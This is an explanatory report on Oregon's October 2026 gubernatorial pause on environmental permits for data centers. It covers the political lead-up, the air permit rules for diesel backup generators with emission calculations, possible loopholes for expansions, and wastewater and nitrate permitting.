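# Oregon's October 2026 pause on environmental permits for data centers

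## Oregon's data centers and the governor's letter of 9 October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Oregon governor Tina Kotek wrote to the head of the state's environmental regulator and told the agency to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. The Legislature had not banned data centers, and a month earlier the governor's office had said the state had no authority to do so. But most large data centers need at least one of these permits before they can be built, so the pause comes close to a halt on construction.

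In the ten weeks before the letter, Kotek went from cancelling a single land sale to calling for a statewide moratorium. A moratorium is a temporary halt on a kind of development, imposed by a body with the legal power to do so.

### What a data center is, and why Oregon has so many

A data center is a building, or a campus of several buildings, full of computer servers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Email, online shops, video streaming and AI models all run in data centers. The servers draw electricity day and night and turn nearly all of it into heat. The operator has to remove that heat, often with water, and keep the servers running when the grid fails, usually with diesel generators. Sal (2026), in *First Look*, describes generators the size of train cars. Environmental regulators oversee data centers because of their diesel exhaust and used cooling water. The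 largest sites, usually built by or for a single cloud company such as Amazon, are called hyperscale data centers.

Companies have been building data centers in Oregon for more than twenty years. The state has no sales tax, which saves companies money when they buy and replace expensive servers. The mild climate reduces the need for cooling, electricity is fairly cheap, and industrial projects can get generous property tax breaks. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), a reprint of an Oregon Capital Chronicle report, lists these attractions and cites Pew Research for Oregon's place among the top ten data center markets in the United States.

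The tax breaks are the contested part. More than 120 data centers have secured them, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). Kotek often says that Oregon cannot be a "cheap date" for the industry. News From The States reported a poll by the Portland firm DHM Research in which nearly three-quarters of Oregon voters opposed property tax incentives for data centers of any kind.

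The Legislature has already made new data centers ineligible for property tax breaks under the state's Enterprise Zones program until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends, through House Bill 4084. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this a moratorium too in *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), but the bill suspends only the tax breaks, so a developer willing to pay the full property tax could still build.

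### Where the data centers are

The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), the state agency that issues air and water pollution permits, counts 39 data center campuses with permits. Loyd (2026), in *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, a set of agency slides from 31 July, gives the breakdown:

| Area | Permitted campuses |
|---|---|
| Hillsboro, west of Portland | 16 |
| Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, in the northeast | 16 |
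| Bend and Prineville, in central Oregon | 4 |
| The Dalles, on the Columbia River | 3 |

KLCC counts "more than 120" data centers, about three times DEQ's 39, probably because it counts buildings rather than campuses. One of Loyd's slides shows a campus with four data center buildings. At three or four buildings to a campus, the two counts are roughly consistent. The distinction matters because a company can grow a great deal by adding buildings to a campus it already has.

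Hillsboro and the northeast have the same number of entries on DEQ's list, but the sizes differ. According to News From The States, the largest data centers are in Umatilla and Morrow counties, followed by those in Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, and then Crook County, which includes Prineville. Most of Amazon's Oregon data centers are in the east of the state. Sal counts 14 of its hyperscale data centers in the Lower Umatilla Basin.

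McNamara (2026), in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*, cites a preliminary report by the governor's Data Center Advisory Committee that attributes about 15% of all employment in thinly populated Morrow County to data centers. For Oregon as a whole, she gives modeled estimates from the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center of 2,630 jobs in data centers and about 10,400 in total, including jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. Those figures cover existing operations, which the governor's letter does not stop. A halt on new building would mostly affect construction jobs. According to the committee's report, these jobs last longer than people assume because a campus expands in cycles over many years.

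DEQ's permits for backup generators also give an indirect measure of how fast the industry has grown. Backup capacity is a rough guide to a data center's size because an operator buys enough to run the site through a power cut. Oregon data centers had permits for 135 megawatts of backup capacity in 2012. The figure jumped to 776 megawatts in 2013 and stayed there through 2017. It then doubled in 2018, reached 2,970 megawatts in 2020 and stood at 5,881 megawatts in 2025. Loyd's figure for 2026 is 6,328 megawatts from 2,482 large generators, or more than 60 generators per campus. By this measure, the industry is about eight times as large as it was in 2017.

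### The agency and its director

Data centers make up a small part of DEQ's work. Oregon DEQ (2025) told state legislators that around 2,500 smaller air pollution sources were under permit, along with about 100 major ones such as pulp mills and power plants. The agency's director, Leah Feldon, reports to the Environmental Quality Commission, which adopts the agency's rules and sometimes delegates decisions to her. In March 2026, for instance, the commission delegated a change in air permit fees to Feldon, who approved it on 22 June, according to Oregon DEQ's page for that rulemaking.

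Feldon is therefore the natural recipient of an instruction about permits. The news reports on the letter do not settle whether a governor has the legal authority to give her one of this kind.

### From a land sale to a statewide pause

In 2025 Kotek signed the POWER Act, which required the largest electric utilities to put data centers in their own rate class, so that data centers would pay for the new power lines and generation they need. In January 2026 she convened the Data Center Advisory Committee to recommend policy. For months afterwards, according to KLCC, she said she would wait for the committee's advice before deciding what to ask of the Legislature.

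Events in Salem, the state capital, overtook that plan. In the last week of July, residents learned that California developers planned to build a $5 billion data center in the city, and they voiced their anger at a city council meeting. The plans involved 32 acres that the state still owned. On 30 July, Kotek directed the Department of Administrative Services to terminate the sale contract, as the Oregon Governor's Office announced in *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land*. Her statement that day was still friendly to the industry in general; she said she believed in "welcoming new investment, including in the technology sector." Dake (2026), in *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*, noted that it was unclear whether the governor could stop the project itself.

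On 7 August Kotek came out in favor of city and county moratoriums that would last until she could review the committee's findings and the Legislature could consider a new law. She said data center companies were taking Oregon out to an expensive dinner and leaving the state with the bill. KLCC reported that by early September a growing number of cities and counties had pursued moratoriums. The Oregon Governor's Office said in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development* that local action was the available route because "the state lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium."

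A month later, on 8 September, Kotek backed a statewide moratorium at a rally in Salem that drew several hundred people. It would last until Oregon could be sure of getting data centers "on our terms", News From The States reported. She asked the Legislature to pass it in 2027. In the meantime, she ordered a state-land pause, which she could do immediately. State agencies had to stop work on any request they had not yet approved to sell, transfer, lease or rent state property for a data center, or to grant an easement, right-of-way or land-use permit for one. *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, gave the end date as 1 July 2027, unless the governor or the Legislature took statewide action before then. That is a little under ten months, though news reports called it roughly a year.

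Kotek's chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, sent the order to agency heads the same day. She asked each agency with a pending request to report it by 14 September and to include any doubtful cases, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek pauses all consideration of state land for data centers* (2026). The governor's office therefore did not know how many projects the pause would affect when she announced it. It seems to have affected few or none. Kotek's office told the Capital Chronicle that by mid-October no state agency was considering a data center on state land or property. Local officials in eastern Oregon did not expect the governor's push to slow the expansion there, as Sierra reported in *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (2026), and their view was reasonable as far as the state-land pause was concerned.

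### What the letter says

The governor's letter of 9 October (the "October letter") also applies to private land. The halt it calls for (the "permit pause") depends on what a company wants to build, regardless of who owns the land. *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026), by Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB), is the fullest account of the letter and its origins.

Kotek's letter told DEQ to stop issuing permits to data centers. It was a reply to an update on air permitting that the agency had sent her on 6 October, which OPB posted under the file name "DEQPermittingImprovements". DEQ had been trying for some time to make permitting quicker and more consistent. A year earlier it had told legislators about a standard template for data center permits and about extending the term of certain permits from five years to ten. Since 2025 it had also offered a streamlined air permit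 to any data center that fitted its generators with a full set of exhaust controls, but Loyd reported that it had not issued one by the end of July 2026.

**The permits.** McNamara comes closest to the wording of this clause. The October letter, in her rendering, names four kinds of permit:

- the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) permit, for discharging wastewater to rivers and other surface water;
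- the Water Pollution Control Facility (WPCF) permit, for discharging treated wastewater to land;
- the Air Contaminant Discharge Permit (ACDP), for smaller sources of air pollution;
- the Title V permit, the federal operating permit for major sources of air pollution.

Kucinski (2026), of DEQ's water quality program, had explained the two water permits to the advisory committee in March. Of the air permits, only the ACDP matters for Oregon's current data centers. Loyd's slides show no major source among them, so none needs a Title V permit. Without Title V, however, the list would not cover a developer planning a much larger data center.

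The accounts differ on whether the pause covers data center expansions. McNamara's version of the permit clause covers permits for the "construction and/or operation of new Data Center facilities" and does not mention expansion. But her opening sentence refers to new or expanded data centers, OPB writes "new or expanding", and the Capital Chronicle says the order applies to new data centers and to expansions.

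If "new" meant only new campuses, Amazon could keep adding buildings around Boardman and Umatilla, and the permit pause would miss much of the growth it seems to target. The pause more likely covers expansions too. OPB and the Capital Chronicle, which both linked to the letter, reported that it does. The narrower phrase can also be read that way, since a new building on an old campus is ordinarily considered a new facility. A company contesting a refusal might still begin by arguing that the phrase covers only new campuses.

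The accounts also differ slightly on what DEQ must stop doing. OPB says it was told to stop issuing permits, the Capital Chronicle says it was told to stop approving them, and McNamara describes a pause on permit applications. If DEQ has only stopped issuing permits, it can keep reviewing applications and have them ready to sign in July 2027. If it has stopped work on applications altogether, developers will face a queue when the pause ends, and the delay will last beyond the official end date.

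The October letter also tells DEQ to stop processing applications from cities and counties to renew or modify their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. This clause covers companies that send their used water into a municipal system and so need no water permit of their own. It is the only part of the letter aimed at local governments, and the only part that, according to OPB, stops DEQ from processing applications as well as issuing permits.

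McNamara gives 1 July 2027 as the end date of the permit pause, which makes it a little under nine months long. The state-land pause ends the same day, but a clause lets the governor or the Legislature end it early or replace it. None of the three news accounts mentions such a clause in the October letter.

Kotek's reason for the pause is that she wants time to settle a policy. She wrote that it would let her "evaluate and digest recommendations forthcoming from the Advisory Committee" and would leave room for reforms that the Legislature might take up in 2027 with her support. The passage that the reporters quote does not mention the condition of Oregon's air or water, or a fault in any company's application. A regulator who refuses a permit normally has to point to something in the application or the rules, and Kotek's reason is based on neither.

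OPB, the Capital Chronicle and McNamara do not mention a definition of "data center" in the letter, a minimum size or any exceptions. If the letter has none, DEQ must decide whether to withhold permits from, for example, a hospital or university that wants a larger server building with a few generators. The pause would not affect a facility too small to need any of the four permits. OPB says most hyperscale data centers could not be built in Oregon without the permits, which leaves open what happens to smaller ones.

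Kaleb Lay, a supporter of the pause and policy director of the nonprofit Oregon Rural Action, told OPB that data center development would stop until the Legislature could act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be."

### How the letter became public

Kotek had announced each of her three earlier steps with a press release, but she sent the October letter on a Friday and said nothing about it in public. The Capital Chronicle reported that over the following days she used her official channels to highlight an executive order on health care costs and her support for immigrant communities.

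The news came from Oregon Rural Action, a group based in La Grande, in eastern Oregon, that has campaigned for a three-year statewide moratorium. The group had obtained the letter and announced it by email on Tuesday 13 October. OPB then got the letter and the DEQ update from the governor's office and published its report late that night.

That evening Kotek met her Republican opponent, state senator Christine Drazan, in the last debate of the governor's race. Data centers had been an issue between them since the summer. OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026) reported that Drazan blamed Kotek for years of "tax giveaways" to the industry. But Drazan had voted against the POWER Act. She supported communities that turned data centers away but opposed what she called an "arbitrary moratorium".

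The letter's timing looks suspicious, but Kotek's motive is unclear. Two-thirds of Oregon voters favored a pause on new data centers for AI in the DHM Research poll, so announcing one on the eve of a debate might have helped her. It would also have given Drazan a new example of the arbitrary moratorium, five weeks after Kotek's office had said the state could not impose one. Or the letter may have been ordinary correspondence with an agency that had written to her three days before. For more than two months, Kotek had declined every request from the Capital Chronicle for an interview about data centers.

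Shannon Kellogg, Amazon Web Services' vice president of public policy for the Americas, told OPB that the directive came "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" with the workers, businesses and towns it would affect. Kellogg said it would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, and halt billions of dollars of planned investment. The company's statements, as quoted by OPB and the Capital Chronicle, gave no breakdown of those figures. Lay, by contrast, thought the pause did not go far enough and told OPB that Oregon needed new laws.

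## Air permits and why a data center needs one

Oregon's air pollution rules cover data centers because of their backup diesel generators. The computers themselves give off heat but no exhaust. A company must have an Air Contaminant Discharge Permit (ACDP) for the generators before it starts building. Of the four permits in the October letter, this one is the most likely to stop construction.

### What DEQ regulates

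Oregon DEQ's template for data center permits, *Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit* (2025), has a table of regulated activities. Emergency power generation has a category number in the table, while data processing is marked "NA". The equipment list has spaces for diesel generators, fire pump engines and exhaust controls, but none for servers.

Cooling towers are not on the list either. DEQ treats most industrial cooling towers as insignificant under *Oregon Administrative Rules (OAR) 340-200-0020*, the definitions section of the state's air quality regulations. OPB's investigation of the industry began with a caller's worry about cooling tower steam. In *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, Ehrlich (2026) recalled finding nothing unusual in the cooling chemicals but a great deal of stored diesel fuel.

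The large generators that Loyd counted at Oregon's data centers average about 2.5 megawatts each. Amazon's PDX-4 data center in Boardman has 98 installed generators, according to Oregon DEQ's page on the site.

According to Oregon DEQ's *Emergency generators and pumps*, an undated note on a rule change, the agency had classed emergency generators as insignificant since the 1990s and generally left them out of permits. It changed the rule because some sites had so many engines that testing alone could emit more than a ton of nitrogen oxides a year.

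The exemption now applies only if a site's emergency engines total no more than 3,000 horsepower. That is about 2.2 megawatts, less than one average data center generator. Above that limit, DEQ counts the emissions of every emergency engine on the site. A small server room with one modest generator can stay under the limit, but a large hospital cannot. Oregon Health & Science University has 18 megawatts of backup power, so the limit would not distinguish its generators from a data center's.

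### Testing, emergencies and dispatch

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine soot that lodges in the lungs. How much a data center emits depends on why its generators are running.

Operators mostly run the generators to test them. They run each one for 30 minutes every two weeks, according to Loyd, and test it for longer under load once a year. The short tests add up to about 13 hours a year, which is close to Amazon's figure of about 12. Federal rules allow up to 100 hours of non-emergency running a year, and most Oregon permits have tighter limits.

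In a power cut, batteries power the servers for about ten minutes and then the generators take over. Federal rules don't limit how many hours an emergency generator may run in an emergency. DEQ checks a data center against air quality standards only for normal operation. It limits emergency running mainly through an annual cap, which requires emissions from tests and emergencies together to stay below 100 tons of each main pollutant.

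A third use is dispatch, in which the local grid operator asks a data center to switch to its own generators so that an overloaded part of the grid does not fail. Federal rules allow 50 hours of this a year, which count toward the 100 hours. Oregon DEQ's *Emergency and Non-Emergency Engines* confirms that a generator can join Portland General Electric's standby program and keep its emergency status if the site is not a major source of hazardous pollutants.

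Loyd noted that most data center permits do not currently allow dispatch. But DEQ's October 2025 template includes the conditions for it, so dispatch may become more common as companies get new permits. The federal government can also set permit limits aside. Ehrlich (2026) reported in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality* that during the past winter's storms, the US Department of Energy let data centers in 14 states and the District of Columbia run on backup power regardless of environmental limits.

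### The ACDP, Title V and the "synthetic minor" source

Data centers hold the Standard ACDP, one of the more demanding of the permit's several forms. Oregon DEQ told legislators in *Air Quality Permitting Improvement Initiatives* (2025) that the ACDP covers both construction and operation for smaller sources.

Title V permits, named after a part of the federal Clean Air Act, are for major sources. Oregon DEQ defines a major source as one with the potential to emit 100 tons a year of a main pollutant such as nitrogen oxides or carbon monoxide. The thresholds for hazardous pollutants are lower, at 10 tons of any one or 25 tons combined.

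"Potential to emit" means the most a site could emit, given its equipment and any enforceable limits on its operation. A data center's large set of diesel generators could emit far more than 100 tons if it ran all year, so the company accepts a cap on fuel or hours that keeps the total below the threshold. DEQ calls a site with such a cap a synthetic minor source. According to Loyd, Oregon's data centers are in this class, so none needs a Title V permit.

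Under DEQ's template, the company may not burn more fuel in any 12 months than would produce 99 tons of nitrogen oxides, including fuel burned in emergencies. A separate limit, usually no more than 39 tons of nitrogen oxides, applies to testing and other non-emergency use.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical campus has 100 generators, about as many as Amazon's PDX-4 has, of 2.5 megawatts each. They just meet the federal "Tier 2" standard for diesel engines of this size, which most of Oregon's existing data centers use. The standard limits nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons to a combined 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, and this example counts all of that as nitrogen oxides.

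At full power the campus emits:

100 generators × 2,500 kW × 6.4 g/kWh = 1,600,000 g, or 1,600 kg an hour

A US ton is 907 kilograms, so the campus reaches 100 tons in about 57 hours.

| Hours at full power in a year | Nitrogen oxides, US tons |
|---|---|
| 13 (the biweekly tests) | 23 |
| 57 | 100 |
| 100 (the federal limit for non-emergency use) | 176 |
| 8,760 (all year) | about 15,500 |

This campus needs the tighter cap in its permit to stay out of Title V, because the federal limit of 100 hours would not be enough by itself.

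Real emissions would differ. Operators usually test at low power, which lowers the first figure. In a blackout, the generators supply only the power the site is using, so the campus would take longer than 57 hours to reach 100 tons. But the federal standard is an average over a test cycle, and an engine can exceed it at some power levels.

The fuel cap offers little protection in a long blackout. Ehrlich reported a limit of around 700,000 gallons a year for each campus, and Ali Mirzakhalili, DEQ's air quality administrator, expected Amazon to exceed it in an extended outage. "We're not going to stop that," he said. DEQ can penalize a company afterwards, but it is unlikely to order a data center to shut down its backup power during an emergency.

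### OPB's estimate for a regional blackout

DEQ sets limits for each campus separately and had not modeled what would happen if a whole cluster lost power at once. Ehrlich tried to find out for Amazon's 14 sites in the Lower Umatilla Basin, which lie within 30 miles of one another along the Columbia River.

Ehrlich used DEQ's permits to build a database of every generator at the 14 sites, except for the cleaner units with exhaust controls at four of them. Two outside groups, Uptime Institute (a consultancy for data center operators) and the Better Data Center Project (which campaigns for cleaner data centers), then used the data to make projections for a range of blackout scenarios. They considered how much power the sites actually use and how many generators would have to run. Ehrlich averaged their projections and published the low-end figure.

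The result was about 9 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. OPB compared that to the emissions from 38,000 semi-trucks driving for an hour, or about twice what all vehicles on Oregon's roads emit in the same time.

OPB's estimate of 9 tons an hour looks reasonable, and probably cautious. Amazon's generators in the basin have a combined rating of about 3,700 megawatts. If they all ran at full power and emitted 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 26 tons an hour. OPB's estimate is about a third of that, which is plausible because operators install more backup than they expect to need. At 9 tons an hour, the 14 sites would take about six and a half days to reach 100 tons each.

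The 9-ton figure is an estimate of what would leave the exhaust pipes, and it does not include soot. How much people would breathe depends on the wind, the height of the pipes and the distance to their homes, and OPB did not model those factors.

Amazon objected more to the estimate's scenario than to its arithmetic. It told Ehrlich early on that its own numbers were much lower, but didn't explain why. Ehrlich found and corrected an error in the first calculations and sent Amazon the final ones, which the company did not challenge. Amazon spokesperson Adrienne Talbot said the estimate assumed that the Umatilla Electric Cooperative's whole territory would lose power at once, which had never happened in the utility's 89 years. Two weeks later, a wildfire cut power to a neighboring cooperative's whole territory for about an hour. A blackout across the basin is unlikely in any given year, but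 the neighboring outage makes Umatilla's 89-year record less reassuring.

Mirzakhalili acknowledged to OPB that if many data centers ran their generators at once during a heatwave or a wildfire, their combined emissions of nitrogen oxides and soot would be "incredibly high."

No one outside Google and DEQ can repeat the exercise for Google's data centers in The Dalles, because Google asked DEQ to keep its list of generators confidential as a trade secret, and DEQ agreed.

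The governor's advisory committee added air quality to its list of topics only after OPB contacted Kotek's office for its investigation. The committee scheduled the discussion for 31 July, the date on Loyd's slides.

### From application to decision

A company that wants a new data center goes through roughly these steps to get its ACDP:

1. The city or county confirms that the project is compatible with local land-use rules. DEQ's template has a space for the name of the local authority and the date of its approval.
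2. The company files an application for a Standard ACDP through DEQ's online system. Under the Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 340-216-0040*, it has to describe the business and its processes and supply a site plan.
3. It also files a health risk assessment for Cleaner Air Oregon, the state's program for toxic air pollutants, and an analysis of whether the generators would break federal air quality standards. New sites have needed the risk assessment since 2018 and the air quality analysis since 2021.
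4. DEQ's permit writers review the filings with the agency's risk assessors and modelers, ask for corrections and draft a permit.
5. DEQ publishes the draft. For a new Standard ACDP, Oregon's public notice rules generally allow at least 35 days for written comments. DEQ holds a hearing if it sees a need for one, or if ten people ask.
6. DEQ considers the comments and issues the permit, changes it or refuses it.

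If the pause stops only the last of these steps, the public could comment on a draft permit that DEQ does not intend to sign before July.

A city or county can block a project at the first step by refusing land-use approval. The local moratoriums that Kotek encouraged in August therefore apply at the start of the process, whereas the permit pause applies at the end.

### Whether a company can build before it has the permit

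Oregon does not let companies build at their own risk while they wait for the permit. If it did, a nine-month pause would matter little, because a large campus takes longer than that to build and the developer could still get the permit before turning on the generators.

Under Oregon Administrative Rule 340-216-0020, no one may "construct, install, establish, develop or operate" a listed source of air pollution without first obtaining an Air Contaminant Discharge Permit (ACDP). Withholding a permit for generators can therefore hold up a whole data center.

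A developer might still argue that the ban covers only the generators, and that it may build the server hall while it waits. The regulations leave some room for that argument because they describe a "part of a source" as a machine or material that produces or emits pollutants, which a concrete hall does not.

The stricter reading is stronger, however. For ACDPs, "construction" means any physical change to a source or part of one, including demolition. The same regulations limit the word to work on equipment that emits when they apply it to New Source Review, a program for larger increases in pollution. DEQ could have used that narrower meaning for ACDPs but did not. The ban also covers "develop" and "establish", which would be odd words to use if the ban applied only to installing generators.

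Few companies are likely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a building before DEQ approves its backup generators. Most customers have little use for a server hall without backup power, and the developer could not be sure of getting approval later.

The letter tells DEQ to stop issuing permits but, in the published accounts, does not tell it to cancel any, so a company that already has its permit is in a different position. Some companies, however, may have permission to build but not yet to operate. Oregon has a separate Construction ACDP, and under Oregon Administrative Rule 340-210-0250, approval to construct is generally not approval to operate. A developer with only a Construction ACDP could finish its building and then have to wait for permission to run the generators. In McNamara's version of the letter, the pause applies to permits for "construction and/or operation", which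 would cover that case.

A company cannot always keep a construction permit in reserve. Where New Source Review rules require it, a Construction ACDP must set an 18-month deadline for starting work, under the Oregon Administrative Rules (*OAR 340-216-0052*).

### Adding generators to an existing campus

Expansions follow different rules, and here the pause may have a gap. A company with an ACDP that wants to change its site sends DEQ a notice of construction. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 340-210-0240* sorts these changes into four types:

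| Type of change | When work may start |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10 days after DEQ receives the notice, unless DEQ rejects the classification |
| Type 2 | 60 days after DEQ receives the notice and fee, unless DEQ rejects the classification |
| Type 3 | When DEQ issues a Construction ACDP or a new or modified Standard ACDP |
| Type 4 | When DEQ issues a new or modified Standard ACDP |

DEQ does not have to issue anything for Type 1 and Type 2 changes. The company can start after a waiting period if the agency does not object, so an instruction to stop issuing permits would not stop these changes.

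How much a company could build this way depends on how far its emissions are below its existing limits. It needs a modified ACDP before it exceeds a site's limit by more than a small amount, which is one ton a year for nitrogen oxides. Suppose a campus adds a building with 16 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, a typical number for a quarter of an Oregon campus. Testing each generator for 13 hours at full power would emit a little under 4 tons of nitrogen oxides in total. A campus that emits 20 tons under a 39-ton limit could add the building without a modified permit, but a campus whose limit matches its existing equipment could not.

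So a company could conceivably add a whole new building by notice, but it would be difficult. The permit also lists the generators and caps the fuel they may burn in tests, and the company would have to show that the new ones fit within those conditions. DEQ decides whether the company has classified the change correctly, and the governor's instruction now gives the agency good reason to look closely. A notice is more realistic for replacing an old generator or making some other small change.

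DEQ can also order a company not to build if the plan conflicts with statutes, rules, regulations or orders. The company then has 20 days to ask for a formal hearing.

### What Title V adds

Data center campuses with their own gas-fired power plants are the most likely to need a Title V permit, because those plants run nearly all the time, while backup generators run for a few hours a year. A 250-megawatt plant running all year would have to emit no more than about 0.04 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour to stay below 100 tons. That is less than a hundredth of the Tier 2 diesel standard. Many gas plants would exceed that rate and become major sources.

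Amazon Data Services, Amazon's data center subsidiary, studied generating power on site in Boardman, Oregon, using fuel cells supplied by a new natural gas pipeline at its PDX109 site. Fuel cells produce electricity without burning the gas and emit much less nitrogen oxide than a turbine, so a campus that used them might not need a Title V permit.

Even for a gas-fired campus, the mention of Title V adds little. Anyone building a future Title V source must also get an ACDP before construction, so a halt on ACDPs alone would have stopped the project. Under federal rules, a new major source generally has up to a year after it starts operating to apply for a Title V permit, so a campus not yet under construction in December 2026 would not need one before July 2027.

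The clause could matter for a site that already has a Title V permit, such as a paper mill or power plant whose owner wants to add a data center. Oregon's rule OAR 340-218-0190 requires the owner of a major source to get DEQ's approval before building, and the change may then have to be added to the Title V permit. No such project appears in the news reports on the letter. Kotek's office most likely listed Title V for completeness.

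### Cleaner generators and other ways round

A company can fit its generators with three kinds of exhaust control. Selective catalytic reduction removes nitrogen oxides by injecting urea into the hot exhaust, a particulate filter catches soot, and an oxidation catalyst reduces carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Together they cut emissions by about 90%, according to Ehrlich. But a generator with controls can cost more than $1 million, almost twice the price of a standard one. In the worked example, a 90% cut would increase the 57 hours to about 570.

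The controls help less in short tests. According to Oregon DEQ's *Data Center Permit*, catalytic reduction takes 15 to 20 minutes to reach its working temperature, so it is ineffective for at least half of a 30-minute test. The soot filter works from the start.

The company still needs a permit. DEQ's streamlined permit spares it some computer modeling and the more detailed health risk assessment, but Oregon DEQ's *Your DEQ Online Submittal Guide* still requires three filings, including an application for a Standard ACDP. That is one of the permits DEQ must withhold under the October letter, and none of the published accounts mentions an exception for cleaner equipment.

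The pause therefore holds up cleaner generators while older ones keep running. Amazon told OPB that all its new data centers would have generators with pollution controls, and Loyd reported growing interest in the streamlined permit. The pause still prevents some pollution, because even a cleaner generator at a new campus adds exhaust rather than replacing an older generator. But if DEQ wanted to use the nine months to reduce diesel exhaust, it would have to address existing sites, which the letter does not cover.

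A data center with no large engines would have a better chance of avoiding the ACDP. It would need batteries that last for hours instead of ten minutes, or other backup power that burns no fuel. David Stockdale, the city manager of Umatilla, has been pursuing a battery storage facility of about a million square feet that could support data centers in a blackout, but he told OPB that slow talks with state land-use regulators had stalled it. A developer is unlikely to get such a system running before July 2027.

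Lane County, which includes Eugene, may also be an exception, because the Lane Regional Air Protection Agency issues ACDPs there instead of DEQ. Kotek addressed her letter to the director of DEQ, and the reports on it do not mention the Lane agency. None of the 39 campuses on DEQ's list is in the county. A developer there could ask the Lane agency for an air permit, but would still have to apply to DEQ for any state water permit the site needed.

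## Water permits and the clause on city wastewater

A data center that cools its servers with water has to dispose of some of that water, and the permit it needs depends on where the water goes. The company can pipe it to a river, spread it on land or send it to a city's sewers. The October letter covers all three.

### What is in the water

Most of the water at data centers is non-contact cooling water. *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, 2026) defines this as water used only to cool machinery and equipment. If none of it leaves the site as wastewater, the company needs no discharge permit.

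In a once-through cooling system, the water absorbs heat and leaves warmer but otherwise much the same. Evaporative cooling uses far less water to remove the same amount of heat, but it leaves the salts behind. If a cooling tower takes in 100 gallons and evaporates 75, the remaining 25 gallons contain all the salt, at four times the original concentration. Operators have to drain this salty water, known as blowdown, and top up the tower with fresh water. Blowdown may also contain chlorine or other biocides, which stop algae and bacteria from growing, and chemicals that protect the pipes from corrosion.

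A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to a letter that Sen. Wyden's office published. If three-quarters of that evaporated, 1.25 million gallons of wastewater a day would remain.

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.45 megajoules of heat, so a cooling tower that evaporates 75,000 gallons a day and drains 25,000 as wastewater removes heat at a rate of about 8 megawatts. At the same ratio, a 100-megawatt data center would drain about 310,000 gallons on a day when it relied entirely on evaporation. It would drain less in cool weather, when outside air can provide some of the cooling.

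### DEQ's four permit options

The federal Clean Water Act requires an NPDES permit for discharges to surface water. State law requires a WPCF permit for discharges to land, mainly to protect groundwater.

Each comes in two forms. DEQ writes a general permit once, for many facilities with similar wastewater, and each company then registers under it. It writes an individual permit for a single site. Kucinski gave the advisory committee these options for data centers:

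| Permit | Where the water goes | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| WPCF general permit 2501 | Land | Up to 25,000 |
| WPCF individual permit | Land | More than 25,000 |
| NPDES general permit 100-J | Surface water | Up to 500,000 |
| NPDES individual permit | Surface water | More than 500,000 |

Both general permits have conditions besides discharge volume, and a data center that does not meet all of them needs an individual permit, however little water it discharges.

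### Three examples

A data center that wanted to spread 30,000 gallons of water a day on nearby fields would need an individual WPCF permit, because that volume is over the limit for permit 2501.

The company could not qualify for the general permit by sending 5,000 gallons to a sewer and the rest to the fields if it adds chemicals to its cooling water to prevent corrosion. Oregon DEQ's *Water Pollution Control Facilities General Permit*, an edition of permit 2501 that ran to July 2023, limits only the water a facility produces for reuse, and it requires a sewer connection anyway. But it allows irrigation only when plants need the water, and it bans every chemical additive except chlorine.

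That edition also lets companies reuse once-through cooling water without registering, so DEQ would have nothing to withhold. This doesn't help a large data center, because warming 25,000 gallons of water a day by 10°C removes only about 46 kilowatts of heat, about what a few racks of servers produce.

A data center that wanted to pipe 400,000 gallons a day to a river would be within the volume limit for 100-J, but its eligibility would also depend on the river. Oregon DEQ's *General Permit National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Waste Discharge Permit* (2024), the current text of 100-J, excludes new discharges to the Columbia, which already has a temperature problem. Boardman, Umatilla and The Dalles are all on the Columbia, so a data center there would need an individual permit to discharge into the river. On the main stem of the Willamette, DEQ has room for only 22 registrations.

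On an eligible river, the company would still have to control the temperature of its discharge, because warm water harms salmon and trout. The permit's main heat formula allows a discharge to warm the river by about 0.3°C after mixing. If the river dilutes the discharge 22 times, the water can leave the pipe 6.6°C (22 × 0.3) above the river's temperature standard. Other limits in the permit may be tighter. Where salmon spawn, for example, the discharge generally can't average more than 13.3°C over a week during the spawning season.

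If the same data center sends its 400,000 gallons to a city sewer instead, it needs the city's permission but not its own DEQ discharge permit. The city treats the water and is responsible to DEQ for what its plant discharges. At 100 gallons of sewage per person per day, a common planning figure, the data center would add as much flow as 4,000 people. That increase would be barely noticeable in Portland but significant in a town the size of Umatilla. Kucinski lists volume, heat and added treatment as the main considerations for the city. Ordinary sewage treatment does not remove dissolved salts, so most would pass through the plant.

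### Nitrate in Morrow County

Discharge to land is especially sensitive in Morrow County, where nitrate from fertilizer and industrial wastewater has leached into the groundwater. Many rural residents drink from wells, and too much nitrate in drinking water is dangerous, particularly for babies.

Evaporation during cooling concentrates the nitrate already in the source water without adding any. Suppose a data center uses groundwater with 8 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per liter, a little below the federal drinking water limit of 10. After three-quarters of the water evaporates, the rest has 32 milligrams per liter. That would exceed the 2501 permit's limit of 30, which applies even to companies with a plan for managing the nutrients. Nitrogen that crops take up does little harm, but if a company spreads more than they can use, the excess can sink back into the groundwater.

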